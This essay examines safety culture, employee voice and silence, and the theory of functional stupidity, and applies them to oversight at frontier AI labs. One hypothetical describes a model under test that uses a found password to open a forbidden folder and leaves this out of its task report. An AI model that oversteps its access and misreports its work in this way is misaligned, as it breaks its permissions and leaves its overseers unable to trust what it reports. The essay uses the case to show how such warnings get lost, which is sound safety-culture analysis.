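# How organizations suppress questioning, and what that means for safety culture in AI labs

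## Safety culture, speaking up and why they matter in AI labs

Safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organization treats hazards when safety conflicts with other goals, such as a launch date or a production target. It includes whether people who doubt a plan say so. Management researchers use *voice* to mean telling someone with the power to act about a problem, doubt or idea at work, and *silence* to mean withholding a relevant concern.

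These ideas developed in nuclear power, aviation and the study of ordinary workplaces. They now matter for companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known as frontier developers or AI labs. Hardly anyone outside the company can examine a new model until it is in use, so the public depends on staff to notice problems and on what happens inside the company once they do.

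### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

The term "safety culture" dates from the investigation of the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. INSAG, a group of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on the accident that year but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues overriding priority and "the attention warranted by their significance".

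Safety culture has two parts: what management does and how individuals respond. Managers write the safety policy, provide staff and money, draw clear lines of authority, and set up an internal unit that checks safety practices and reports to senior management. For individuals, INSAG put "a questioning attitude" first. Before starting a safety-related task, workers should ask what could go wrong, whether anything about the situation is unusual, and whether they know enough to proceed. Managers should discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that leads people to hide their errors.

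INSAG's questions cover how to do a task safely, but not whether the task is worth doing or whether its schedule makes sense. Questioning the assumptions and goals of one's work is called reflexivity. A lack of reflexivity that the organization supports is part of what the management scholars Mats Alvesson and André Spicer call functional stupidity.

In 1986 INSAG, an IAEA group, relied on Soviet officials, who blamed Chernobyl's operators almost entirely. By 1992 it had better information and revised its judgment. Because of a design fault, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could at first speed the reaction up under some conditions. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered this in 1983, three years before the explosion, but nobody corrected the rods or made sure that the operators of similar reactors knew. The staff at Chernobyl also did not know the nature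 and causes of a 1975 accident in a reactor of the same type at the Leningrad plant. INSAG still thought that Chernobyl's operators had made bad decisions on the night, but it traced the accident there to a deficient safety culture across the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

### Reason's account of a safety culture

The British psychologist James Reason complained that INSAG's definition describes an ideal but not how to reach it. There is still no universal definition, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body. Those in use range from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic".

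Reason (1997) argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that managers can do little to change people's values directly, but they can change practices, which in time changes how people think. In his view, an organization needs information most, because people forget to be afraid after long stretches without an accident, and reports of errors and near misses are the best way to keep them wary.

Getting those reports takes a *reporting culture*, in which people are willing to admit mistakes. Reason listed what stops them: the extra work, a wish to forget the incident, doubt that management will do anything, and above all fear of trouble for themselves or their colleagues. Willingness to report therefore depends on a *just culture*, in which everyone knows which conduct is acceptable and which is not. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty, which he thought the workforce would find unfair. He recommended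 a test from the aviation writer Neil Johnston, in which you imagine someone else with the same training and experience in the same situation. If that person would probably have done the same thing, blame only hides the faults of the system. Reason also described a scheme in which the US Federal Aviation Administration waived penalties for pilots who broke a rule inadvertently and reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver did not apply if the incident involved a crime or an accident, or if the pilot had a violation on record from the previous five years.

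Reason added two more components. In a *flexible culture*, authority can move to the people with the relevant expertise. On US aircraft carriers, rank governs routine work, but when the pace of flying rises, senior non-commissioned officers advise commanders and direct lieutenants. In a *learning culture*, people draw the right conclusions from reports and carry out the needed reforms. Reason thought the reforms were much harder than the analysis.

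*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people at the controls. Others come from latent conditions, such as an untrustworthy alarm or a shortage of staff, which can lie dormant for years. Active failures are hard to foresee, but an organization can fix latent conditions before an accident happens, provided that the people who work among them report what they see.

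The size of safety culture's effect is less certain. In 1995, passengers on the most dangerous airlines faced 42 times the risk of those on the safest. Reason attributed most of the gap to culture, but he didn't measure its effect separately from that of national and company resources. Investigators also tend to diagnose a bad culture after an accident, when the diagnosis is easy. And an organization can have every component of a safety culture on paper but not in practice. Reason warned that anyone convinced that their organization has a good safety culture is almost certainly mistaken. He suggested asking how many levels of management separate the person in charge of safety information from the chief executive, and whether a safety post is a good career move or a place to put people whose careers are over.

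### Voice, silence and exit

Voice and silence are individual behaviors, whereas safety culture is a characteristic of an organization. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns, information about problems, or opinions about work to someone higher in the organization, and silence as withholding such input. Someone who has nothing to say is therefore not silent in this sense. When nobody objects at a meeting, the person chairing it usually cannot tell whether everyone is satisfied, several people are holding back, or nobody has thought about the matter.

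Much of the research on voice goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. According to Levine's summary in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* (2013), loyalty leads people to choose voice when both are possible.

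People are more likely to leave an organization than to speak up. Hirschman reckoned that leaving ("exit") generally requires no sacrifice unless a person feels loyalty, whereas speaking up ("voice") takes time, effort and sometimes money. He later limited this reasoning to normal times, after the American protests of 1970 reminded him how readily people speak out in a crisis. Exit can also undermine voice, because the members who leave may be the most valuable ones (Hirschman, 1994). *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) points out that employees without a voice may quit, or may stay and suffer quietly in the hope that things will improve.

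A researcher at an AI lab who thinks a model is unsafe faces the same choice. If she resigns, colleagues may take notice, but she can no longer observe the model and the lab loses someone who understood the problem. If she argues, she uses up time and goodwill. If she stays and keeps quiet, nobody else knows she had a concern.

### How a frontier developer works

AI labs divide their work in broadly the same way, though titles and reporting lines differ. Research teams design and train models. Product teams turn the models into services for customers, usually working toward a launch date. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them behave as intended, and build safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests. Senior executives divide money, staff and computing power among these groups and decide when to release a model. A board of directors oversees the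 executives, but its members learn about most technical matters from them.

The people who know most about a model seldom decide what to do with it. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings opinion piece by a venture capitalist, argues that lab staff may spot risks before their leaders do and that their scarce skills give them unusual power. But it concedes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, because leaders control the budgets.

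Most of the leading labs have committed to a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing models and for the safeguards required at each level of risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must then have adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold by opening up a new kind of threat,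 the company also needs safeguards during development.

Some of these promises now have legal force. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that under SB 53, a California law, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to one million dollars each time they fail to follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk.

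A framework still needs people who are willing to raise doubts. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Somebody has to judge whether the test results show that much help, and whether the tests brought out everything the model can do. A tester who suspects the tests missed something has to say so, because the scores alone will look reassuring.

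Outsiders can supply only part of this scrutiny. The European code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, but outside evaluators depend on the developer for access and documents. Developers also use models internally, where customers and independent researchers cannot observe them. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers do these assessments themselves. If a team drops a test for lack of time, or sees something odd during training and does not investigate, the only evidence may be in the company's files and the memories of the people who were there.

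### Five steps from noticing to acting

A concern goes through five steps before it makes a difference. Someone notices a problem. That person questions it, treating it as a possible reason to change the plan instead of explaining it away. They then tell someone else. Managers pass the concern upward without changing its meaning. Finally, someone with authority acts on it, by changing the plan or by examining the concern and giving reasons for going ahead.

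A hypothetical case shows how each step can fail. A lab is about to release a model that writes and runs software on its own. A week before the launch, a tester named Lena gives the model 200 tasks in a closed test environment. In three of them, the model comes across a folder it doesn't have permission to open, finds a password in another file, uses it to open the folder, and doesn't mention any of this in its report on the task.

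Lena may never find out. The scoring program counts a task as a success if the finished software runs, and it runs in all three cases. With a week to go, she reads only the records of failed tasks.

Suppose Lena does read the three records. She may blame the behavior on a careless test set-up, since no sensible customer would keep a password there. An earlier model did something similar and no harm came of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of warning signs "normalization of deviance", and it can begin this way. Lena's job is also only to run the tests, so judging whether they are good enough to justify a launch feels like somebody else's responsibility.

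If she does begin to doubt, she may keep it to herself. Three cases in 200 look like weak evidence, the product team has worked through two weekends, her manager has promised results by Friday, and she joined the company four months ago. Whether she speaks up will depend partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks such as disagreeing.

Suppose Lena tells her manager. He has to fit forty results on one page, and he writes that the model showed minor permission anomalies in 1.5% of tasks. A vice president shortens this to "no blocking issues". Neither of them has lied, but the executive who approves the release never learns that the model concealed what it had done, which was what worried Lena.

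Lena's concern may also reach the executive in full and still change nothing. The executive might read her note, agree that it is troubling, and ask for an investigation after the launch without naming anyone to run it. Or the lab's framework might have a threshold for cyberattacks but none for a model that hides its actions, so no rule calls for a delay and nobody wants to order one without a rule. Going ahead might even be the right decision. INSAG's standard of attention in proportion to significance requires only that someone with authority weigh Lena's evidence before deciding, even if they decide against her.

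A concern has to get through all five steps, so modest losses at each one compound. If, for illustration, four in five concerns survived each step, only about a third would survive all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, the steps also affect one another. If Lena has watched executives shelve earlier warnings, she has less reason to speak up, and perhaps less reason to look closely. Fixing one step may also leave the others unchanged. An anonymous hotline might help Lena speak up, but it wouldn't give her time to read the records.

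## How organizations keep doubts from forming

A hotline also would not help someone who has no doubts to report. Staff can read every record available to them and still never ask whether the plan makes sense. Mats Alvesson and André Spicer think that organizations often encourage this failure to question, and even benefit from it until something goes wrong. Their theory of functional stupidity is about the moment when someone who has noticed a problem either takes it seriously or explains it away.

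In *A stupidity-based theory of organizations* (2012), Alvesson and Spicer argued that companies rely partly on people leaving some questions alone. They objected to a common assumption among management scholars that companies succeed by hiring clever people and using their knowledge.

### What people stop doing

Alvesson and Spicer define functional stupidity as an inability or unwillingness to think in anything but narrow, cautious ways.

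*Lack of reflexivity* means people do not question the beliefs and norms around them, which seem natural or at least inevitable. The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American corporations, and one told him that doing right at work meant doing what your boss wanted. A manager who accepts this never has to judge whether an instruction is good.

*Lack of justification* means that people neither ask for reasons nor give them. In *The Stupidity Paradox*, a book for general readers, Alvesson and Spicer (2016) illustrate this with the same corporations, which launched one improvement program after another. Many managers privately thought the programs were nonsense, but they eagerly supported each one in public while top management was pushing it, never asked why the company was doing it, and quietly dropped it later.

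*Lack of substantive reasoning* means working out how to reach a goal efficiently without asking what the goal is or what will follow from it. For example, an accountant may reduce a complicated matter to a few figures without considering what the figures stand for or whether it is right to base a decision on them.

Jackall's managers had doubts about the programs but kept them private. So the theory covers some of what other researchers call silence, as well as cases in which no doubt forms. Alvesson and Spicer do not always distinguish the two, which makes their ideas harder to test.

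They call this stupidity functional because it often brings benefits, at least for a while. They contrast it with plain stupidity, as when Swedish executives used company jets to take themselves and their dogs hunting, an obvious blunder that damaged the company. Functional stupidity looks normal to people in the organization, and employers often reward it.

### Low intelligence, bounded rationality and groupthink

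Someone can be very intelligent and functionally stupid at the same time. A person may be highly skilled at improving a product but never ask whether anybody needs it. Alvesson and Spicer think you have to be fairly bright to do this well, since you still have to be good at the job.

The economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality* is that people settle for good-enough decisions because they have limited time, information and ability to process that information. More time or better information should therefore lead to better decisions. Alvesson and Spicer trace functional stupidity to power and motivation instead, so extra time alone should not cure it. If Lena, the tester in the earlier example, reads only the failed tasks because the launch is a week away, that is bounded rationality. It becomes functional stupidity if she has a month, reads everything and still feels that questioning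 a launch is not what testers do. Simple ignorance differs from both because someone can cure it by supplying the missing facts.

*Groupthink*, a term associated with the psychologist Irving Janis, describes a close-knit group whose members want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Alvesson and Spicer mention it only in passing, as one of the more serious kinds of irrationality. Groupthink typically explains a bad decision by a small group whose members deal with one another directly. Functional stupidity, by contrast, can affect a company of thousands without being tied to any particular meeting or decision, and can last for years because people gain from it.

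The remedies would differ too. A board caught in groupthink might reconsider its plan if it invited an outsider to argue against it, but an outsider would make little difference in a company that promotes people for staying on message. In practice the two problems can be hard to tell apart, because a warm, close-knit workplace can produce both.

### How managers discourage questions

Alvesson and Spicer's explanation begins with companies in rich countries, which can produce more than people would buy unprompted and so work hard to create demand through advertising, branding and public relations. These companies direct some of this effort at their own staff, with mission statements, culture programs and grand job titles. Employees who believe in the company's image are better at selling it, and doubters make it harder to sell.

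Alvesson and Spicer call this an economy of persuasion. They think image work has spread widely, but accept that farming, manufacturing and research-based industries concentrate more on making things. They add that people on a farm or in a small factory get feedback that soon shows them what works. People in an advertising agency or a corporate support department often cannot tell, so they focus on looking good instead.

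One of the two authors studied an example, an IT consultancy with about 500 staff, called CCC in the book. It told clients that it combined computing with business strategy, and most of its staff believed this explained its success. Yet nearly all the staff were programmers and systems analysts, and very few knew much about strategy. A former senior manager later called the idea "a myth, a sales trick".

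An image like this can't survive much questioning. Alvesson and Spicer use the term *stupidity management* for the ways managers, and sometimes colleagues or consultants, limit how far employees think. These people block what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called communicative action, a conversation in which anyone may challenge a claim and participants try to reach agreement by giving reasons. The 2012 paper lists four ways of blocking it.

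The bluntest method is direct suppression. The head of one advertising agency told his copywriters never to visit the factories that made the products, because knowing the truth would make the advertisements harder to write. More often the pressure is milder. Junior staff at a management consultancy who complained about understaffing became known as "show-stoppers", and employees of a large corporation who raised ethical questions came to seem a little odd and not quite reliable enough for important work.

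Managers can also set the agenda to keep certain subjects from being discussed. CCC had a rule against criticizing without a constructive suggestion. The rule may well have cut down on idle complaint, but the person who finds a problem often can't solve it. Under such a rule, a programmer who discovers that a client's system is losing data has to stay quiet until she knows how to stop it.

Another method is to spread an ideology, a set of values that makes questioning look like a fault. Some companies prize action so highly that careful analysis seems like dithering. In one organization going through a series of changes, ambitious managers pushed them through to build their reputations and moved on before the results were known. Alvesson and Spicer grant that real emergencies call for speed but think such emergencies are rare.

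Finally, managers can offer people an identity, which the paper calls a subject position, that leaves no room for doubt. Its main example is "leader" and "follower". A middle manager who comes to think of herself as a leader gains self-esteem. Her staff become followers, who keep to their own tasks and rely on her to think about strategy and values.

The methods often work together. Alvesson and Spicer found all four in CCC's one rule about criticism. It required people to be quiet, postponed awkward subjects until somebody had a solution, made a positive attitude a virtue, and defined a good member of the company.

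Little of this felt like repression to the people at CCC. Everyone from secretaries to the heads of subsidiaries took a one-week course in the company's philosophy. Managers went to the parties and joined in the cooking classes and the choir, so they knew a good deal about how their staff felt. Employees could veto the appointment of a manager they disliked. The 2016 book, which sorts the methods differently, calls this approach *seduction*. It also lists *authority*, *naturalization* (presenting a practice as the only possible one) and *opportunism* (appealing to people's self-interest). Employees play a larger part in opportunism, since they may go along with an idea they doubt to help their careers.

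### How employees censor themselves

Managers cannot supervise what people think, so the theory depends on employees suppressing some of their own doubts. Alvesson and Spicer call this *stupidity self-management*. People talk to themselves about their work all day, and they can stop when the conversation becomes uncomfortable. Alvesson and Spicer suggest that most of us need somebody else to confirm a doubt before we take it seriously. If colleagues will not discuss it, we tend to let it go.

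At CCC, hardly anyone mentioned problems, so employees who ran into one tended to think that they were mistaken or that the problem was an exception. Some began to wonder what was wrong with them, because they seemed to be the only ones bothered. Each employee who kept quiet gave the others more reason to think that all was well.

People also reinterpreted what they saw. One CCC consultant said that the company had only two levels, consultants and the heads of subsidiaries. He then mentioned that someone had told him which project he would be working on. When the researcher asked whether this person was a manager, the consultant said yes, and that this person worked directly below the head of the subsidiary. Others held on to the idea that they did strategic work by saying that it would come later, or by counting any contact with a client's senior managers as strategic.

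The book's most serious example comes from Ford. In the early 1970s, Dennis Gioia's job was to search reports on faulty cars for patterns that might justify a recall. In 1973 he went to a company warehouse to see a burned-out Pinto, and it shocked him. He raised the matter with colleagues, who pointed out that he had only two or three reports and told him to come to his senses. He decided that he had let emotion sway him and that he could not prove a defect. Ford did not recall the Pinto until 1978, and Alvesson and Spicer think Gioia's decision probably contributed to more deaths.

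In this account, Gioia's colleagues gave him a respectable reason to discount what he had seen, and he accepted it without anyone threatening him. He also said he had bigger and more urgent problems at the time, so what happened was partly due to an ordinary shortage of attention. His colleagues had a point that there was no proof, but they may have been wrong to treat that as a reason to stop looking.

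Not everyone censors themselves, according to the paper. Some people keep their distance from the organization and go on thinking critically, some play along without believing, and others resist or leave.

### Certainty, dissonance and two feedback loops

People who stop questioning feel more certain. They worry less, they know what they want from their careers, and they avoid a reputation for making trouble. The organization saves the time it would have spent explaining itself, and its members stay committed to plans whose results nobody can predict. Alvesson and Spicer think these benefits are real, and even advise managers to maintain a certain amount of functional stupidity.

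CCC benefited in these ways for years. Its staff got on well and worked extra hours for average pay, while the company charged its clients premium prices. Clients were often impressed, and one compared the company to a religion.

When the official story and people's experience differ too much, a condition the paper calls *dissonance*, individuals may become cynical or regret their choice of career. The organization may also make expensive mistakes because nobody has examined its assumptions. Some of CCC's subsidiaries took the sales pitch literally and hired costly people who knew both computing and strategy, but most customers wanted simpler work for which these recruits were overqualified. When a recession hit, small difficulties grew into crises because people who had learned to avoid bad news were slow to discuss it, and their sense of community made it hard to let anyone go.

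Two feedback loops can follow from this point. In one, functional stupidity reinforces itself. People who ask no awkward questions win promotions and enjoy a pleasant workplace, which they take as proof that things are going well. When something threatens that belief, they defend it by thinking even less about it. In the other loop, the dissonance becomes impossible to ignore and people start to reflect. They may ask how they could have been so stupid, or whether their work is worth doing. According to the book, John Sculley, an executive at Pepsi, began to reflect in this way when Steve Jobs, trying to hire him for Apple, asked if he meant to sell sweetened water for the rest of his life.

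Disasters do not always lead organizations to reflect. Alvesson and Spicer describe how an inquiry into an Australian public broadcaster led people to ask what the organization was for. But in the British inquiries into the 2008 banking crisis, bank heads often tried to avoid both blame and self-examination.

The reinforcing loop is easy to see at CCC. The company's growth seemed to confirm its view of itself, and the cheerful habits of the good years lasted into the recession, when it most needed to hear about its problems. CCC shows less sign of the other loop. The most candid remarks about the business concept came from a few senior managers who had already left. Even the manager who called the concept a myth saw nothing wrong with it, because it had worked at the time.

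The case shows how the parts of the theory could fit together, but it is weak evidence that they caused what happened. CCC was founded while demand for IT consultants was rising fast, so it might have grown even with a much less cheerful culture. Alvesson and Spicer also do not compare it with a similar company whose staff argued more, so we cannot tell whether such a company would have coped better with the recession.

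### Studies since 2012

The most direct follow-up is *Slipping into functional stupidity* (2017) by Roland Paulsen, a colleague of Alvesson's at Lund University. Paulsen drew on ethnographic work at the Swedish Public Employment Service to examine how employees came to carry out tasks they would rather not have done.

Paulsen concluded that functional stupidity is a passing state rather than a personality trait. People slip into it to get through the day, and they can think about it critically afterward. He distinguished ten "stupidity rationales", the reasons employees gave for complying. Improbable Research's *Functional Stupidity* (2016), a short notice of the study, lists all ten, including constructiveness, defeatism, work ethic, machismo and fun. Another, "healthism", is the belief that staying positive protects you from burnout.

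Alvesson and Spicer's original theory was mostly about people whose doubts fade or never form, but the employees Paulsen studied had doubts and could explain them. They set those doubts aside while they worked. If he is right, asking people about their work when they have time to think may bring out concerns that nobody hears during a busy day.

His method has limits. People explaining their past behavior may give reasons that occurred to them only later. A study of one agency also cannot show how common the behavior is elsewhere, or how much of it managers cause.

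Johansson and Seing (2022) found a more mixed picture at the same agency. For *Practising empty talk*, they carried out 43 interviews and observed work at two local offices after the agency adopted a philosophy called self-leadership. Caseworkers both went along with the new language and resisted it. The managers' talk also caused uncertainty, whereas Alvesson and Spicer would expect such talk to produce certainty. The study was not designed to test their theory, but it suggests that employees do not simply absorb what management tells them.

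Alvesson and Einola (2018), in *Excessive work regimes and functional stupidity*, examined why people accept extremely long hours and named five causes: interest in the work, rewards such as pay, organizational norms, a feeling of owing something in return, and the wish to belong to an elite. Long hours also leave people little time outside work, making it harder to see their situation from a distance. Lomellini (2024), in *How Much Stupidity Do Organisations Need?*, points out that their argument is largely theoretical. Its illustrations come from an earlier study of a consulting firm and from unfinished research on junior investment bankers, who worked nearly 100 hours a week.

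### Objections to the theory

Butler's *Functional stupidity* (2016), published in the journal *ephemera*, is the best-known attack on the 2012 paper. Butler complained that the paper generalizes about "some organizations" and "many instances" without drawing on evidence. This is a little harsh, because the paper cites earlier fieldwork, including the research at CCC. But its authors picked those cases to illustrate a theory they already held, and did not say what they would have expected to find if the theory were false.

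Butler also found that the paper uses its central term inconsistently. Early on, stupidity is functional because not thinking brings benefits. Toward the end, "functional" refers to the benefits and "stupidity" to the risks, so the harm seems to come from too much stupidity. The paper tells managers to strike a balance but doesn't say how much is too much or how they could find out. The 2016 book offers more practical help, such as regular sessions for questioning current practices, but it still says the balance is hard to assess.

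Butler's most serious charge is that functional stupidity benefits only senior managers. Alvesson and Spicer observe that many organizational practices would be hard to justify, and that having to justify them would spread doubt. They count avoiding this as an advantage of functional stupidity. Butler replies that the doubts may be fully warranted. Suppose employees want to know how the company treats its cheap overseas labor. Discouraging the question saves money and trouble, but it doesn't help the overseas workers or the employees who wanted an answer. An account of what is functional has to say whom it benefits, and the 2012 paper seldom does.

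The two reviewers of Butler's article also disagreed about the theory. One called the 2012 paper shoddy and thought Butler had been too generous, while the other thought it a valuable starting point despite its inconsistencies. Alvesson has stood by the theory, arguing in *Rated* (2018) that people may have underestimated the value of functional stupidity.

The concept of functional stupidity is also easy to apply too broadly. Alvesson and Spicer's favorite large-scale example is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had hired scientists to build mathematical models of the markets, and hardly anyone challenged the models while they made money. But the main reason Alvesson and Spicer give is that most bankers did not understand the models. By their own definitions, that is ignorance, which better information could have cured, rather than functional stupidity. Lomellini also finds the causes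 of functional stupidity unclear and describes the few empirical studies as fairly exploratory. Researchers have reported it among Swedish public employees and investment bankers, two groups whose workplaces have little in common.

It is hard to judge fairly which questions people should have asked, because hindsight makes the answer seem obvious after an accident. Nobody can question everything, and much of what looks like thoughtlessness is reasonable trust in colleagues. Sometimes the disagreement is only about values. Alvesson and Spicer make fun of Pepsi's executives for fighting over market share as though they were in the Marines, but some of those executives may have thought it over and decided that they liked the contest. Alvesson and Spicer do at least include themselves, and describe academic life as a hothouse for functional stupidity, in which scholars labor over articles that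 few people read.

Paulsen has a better answer. He looks at compliance that conflicts with the employee's own values, so the standard comes from the employee rather than the observer. But this leaves out true believers. A consultant at CCC who never felt any conflict would not count, even though Alvesson and Spicer set out to explain people like him.

### What would count against it

The two feedback loops make the theory hard to refute because together they can explain opposite outcomes. One explains why employees stop asking questions (functional stupidity reinforces itself), and the other explains why they start (dissonance makes them reflect). The theory does not yet predict which of these will happen or when, so it cannot be tested.

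The theory's parts are easier to check separately. If people began to question a plan as soon as they had more time and information, bounded rationality would be enough to explain their earlier silence. If staff at advertising agencies questioned their work as much as staff at small factories do, the link between a lack of questioning and an economy of persuasion would look doubtful.

Alvesson and Spicer proposed studies that compare different kinds of organizations and follow people over time to see, for instance, whether newcomers ask for reasons more often than experienced staff. They also suggested asking employees about their doubts and their attempts to raise them, without necessarily mentioning functional stupidity.

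A stronger test would be an experiment in which a company with a rule like CCC's drops it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and researchers interview everyone in confidence before the change and six months later. If the rule had kept doubts from forming, people in the teams without it should develop more doubts. If they only speak more openly about doubts they already had, that would count against the theory's central claim and suggest that employees under the rule see problems but think it dangerous or useless to mention them.

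## Why employees who see a problem stay silent

An employee can be sure that something is wrong and still decide not to mention it. Researchers have traced that decision to how much people expect speaking up to hurt them, how likely they think it is to change anything, and unspoken rules about when it is proper to speak.

Whether employees speak up depends on both what they expect to lose and how likely they think a fix is. Suppose Lena, the tester whose model found and used a password without permission, values fixing the problem at 100 points and expects to lose 10 points' worth of goodwill by raising it. Speaking up is worth it to her if she thinks the chance of a fix is better than one in ten. If her manager has shelved her last three warnings, she may put the chance at one in twenty and keep quiet, although nobody has threatened her and she expects to lose no more goodwill than before.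 If she sees no chance at all, even a trivial loss is enough to stop her. So a company that protects people from punishment but never acts on their reports should expect few reports.

### What people fear

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 people about times when they had kept quiet at work. All were part-time MBA students with full-time jobs in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable taking problems to the people above them.

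Most of the issues were ordinary. Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 about how the organization worked or could work better, and eight about ethics or fairness. A man at a not-for-profit organization said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

Most people gave more than one reason for their silence.

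| Reason for staying silent | People who gave it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or junior position | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Worry about hurting someone else | 8 |
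| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

These numbers are too small to show whether fear or futility matters more. But much of the fear seems to have been social, since more people worried about their reputation or relationships than about formal punishment. Some kept quiet out of kindness. One woman did not want to go over her boss's head because she liked him, and one man did not want to embarrass his predecessor, who was about to retire.

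Milliken and colleagues suggested how a bad reputation could hurt an employee's career without anyone deciding to punish her. Once coworkers see her as a troublemaker, they trust her less and assume her questions are meant to cause trouble. They leave her out of discussions and stop cooperating with her, which hurts her work and her chances of promotion. The researchers presented this as speculation, and it describes what people expected to happen rather than what had happened to them. Still, a promise not to fire employees for speaking up will do little to reassure someone who expects this.

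An employee deciding whether to speak up may also overestimate the risk, because people who are afraid more easily remember information that fits their fear.

The sample was small, fairly young and made up of students who volunteered after hearing what the study was about. Young people may be more inclined to blame their silence on inexperience. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) used data from 439 full-time employees and found that withholding information did not differ by gender, education or income. That paper did not compare newcomers with veterans, so inexperience may still matter, but its result counts against the idea that silence is mainly a problem of low-status staff.

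### How silence spreads through an organization

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. A woman who had worked at an internet consulting firm said that everybody there knew there was a problem, nobody spoke up, and many people quit.

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) uses the term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. The paper tries to explain why silence can be the usual response across a whole company, which differences between individual employees cannot easily account for. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's later version of the argument for general readers, starts with an organization's leaders.

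Senior managers, like most people, dislike being told that they have made a mistake. Criticism from subordinates bothers them more than criticism from their own bosses, because they consider it less accurate and more of a threat to their authority. Many also assume, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested and cannot be trusted, that management knows best about anything important, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization while dissent is a sign of trouble.

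Managers who think this way make decisions among themselves and create few channels for information to travel upward. They see little point in surveying staff. When employees object to a planned change, these managers assume the employees feel threatened by it or have not understood it. If they want feedback, they ask people likely to agree with them.

Employees then compare notes, and together they may conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken call this shared perception a climate of silence. It can be stronger than the facts justify, because much of the evidence is second-hand. Suppose someone disagrees with a plan in a meeting and soon afterward misses a promotion. Colleagues who don't know why she missed it may blame the disagreement, and gossip can turn their guess into a common belief that the company punishes dissent. A dismissal at an AI lab could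 have the same effect, whatever the real reason for it.

Silence is also self-reinforcing, because employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, and managers take this as proof that they were right not to trust their staff.

Some conditions should make silence more likely. Top managers who have worked together for years rarely question the assumptions they share. In a company with many layers, they seldom meet the people at the bottom. Employees form a shared view more easily if they resemble one another, stay for a long time and depend on one another to get their work done, so even a close, stable team may stay silent.

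The model unsurprisingly fits the interviews well, since the same two researchers helped conduct them. The links between its parts rest mostly on reasoning from other research, and some are hard to test because they point in different directions. Under the model, hiring executives from outside should widen the gap between managers and staff and so encourage silence, yet Morrison and Milliken also recommend bringing in new top managers to end it. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey shows that many supervisors see a problem, but not that executives' fears and beliefs cause it.

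### Rules that people bring with them

Some people keep quiet even when their boss wants to hear from them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, proposed that employees take for granted certain beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The researchers began with interviews at a large corporation, then surveyed people elsewhere to check whether they held similar beliefs. In two further studies, they developed a questionnaire and found that the beliefs helped predict silence even after they accounted for other known influences.

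They measured five such beliefs:

| Implicit voice theory | What the employee believes |
|---|---|
| Presumed target identification | Managers feel that they own current practices, so they will take a criticism of the practice personally. |
| Need solid data or solutions | You should not raise a problem until you can prove it or know how to fix it. |
| Don't bypass the boss upward | Raising a problem in front of your boss's superiors is disloyal. |
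| Don't embarrass the boss in public | You should tell your boss privately first, so that she has time to prepare. |
| Negative career consequences | People who point out problems get worse evaluations and fewer promotions. |

Lena could run into all of them in one afternoon. If her manager designed the test, he may take her finding as an insult. Three cases in 200 may not seem like solid enough evidence. Writing to the vice president would mean going around her manager, and bringing it up at the launch meeting would embarrass him. She also has an evaluation coming up. Nobody has told her any of this. If employees already believe they need a solution before they speak up, a company doesn't need a rule like CCC's against criticism without a constructive suggestion.

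Most of these beliefs are sensible some of the time. Checking the data first prevents false alarms, and a boss who hears about a problem in private may be more willing to fix it. The beliefs become a problem when people apply them without asking whether they fit the case. If a launch is two days away, for example, an employee who waits for solid data may speak up too late.

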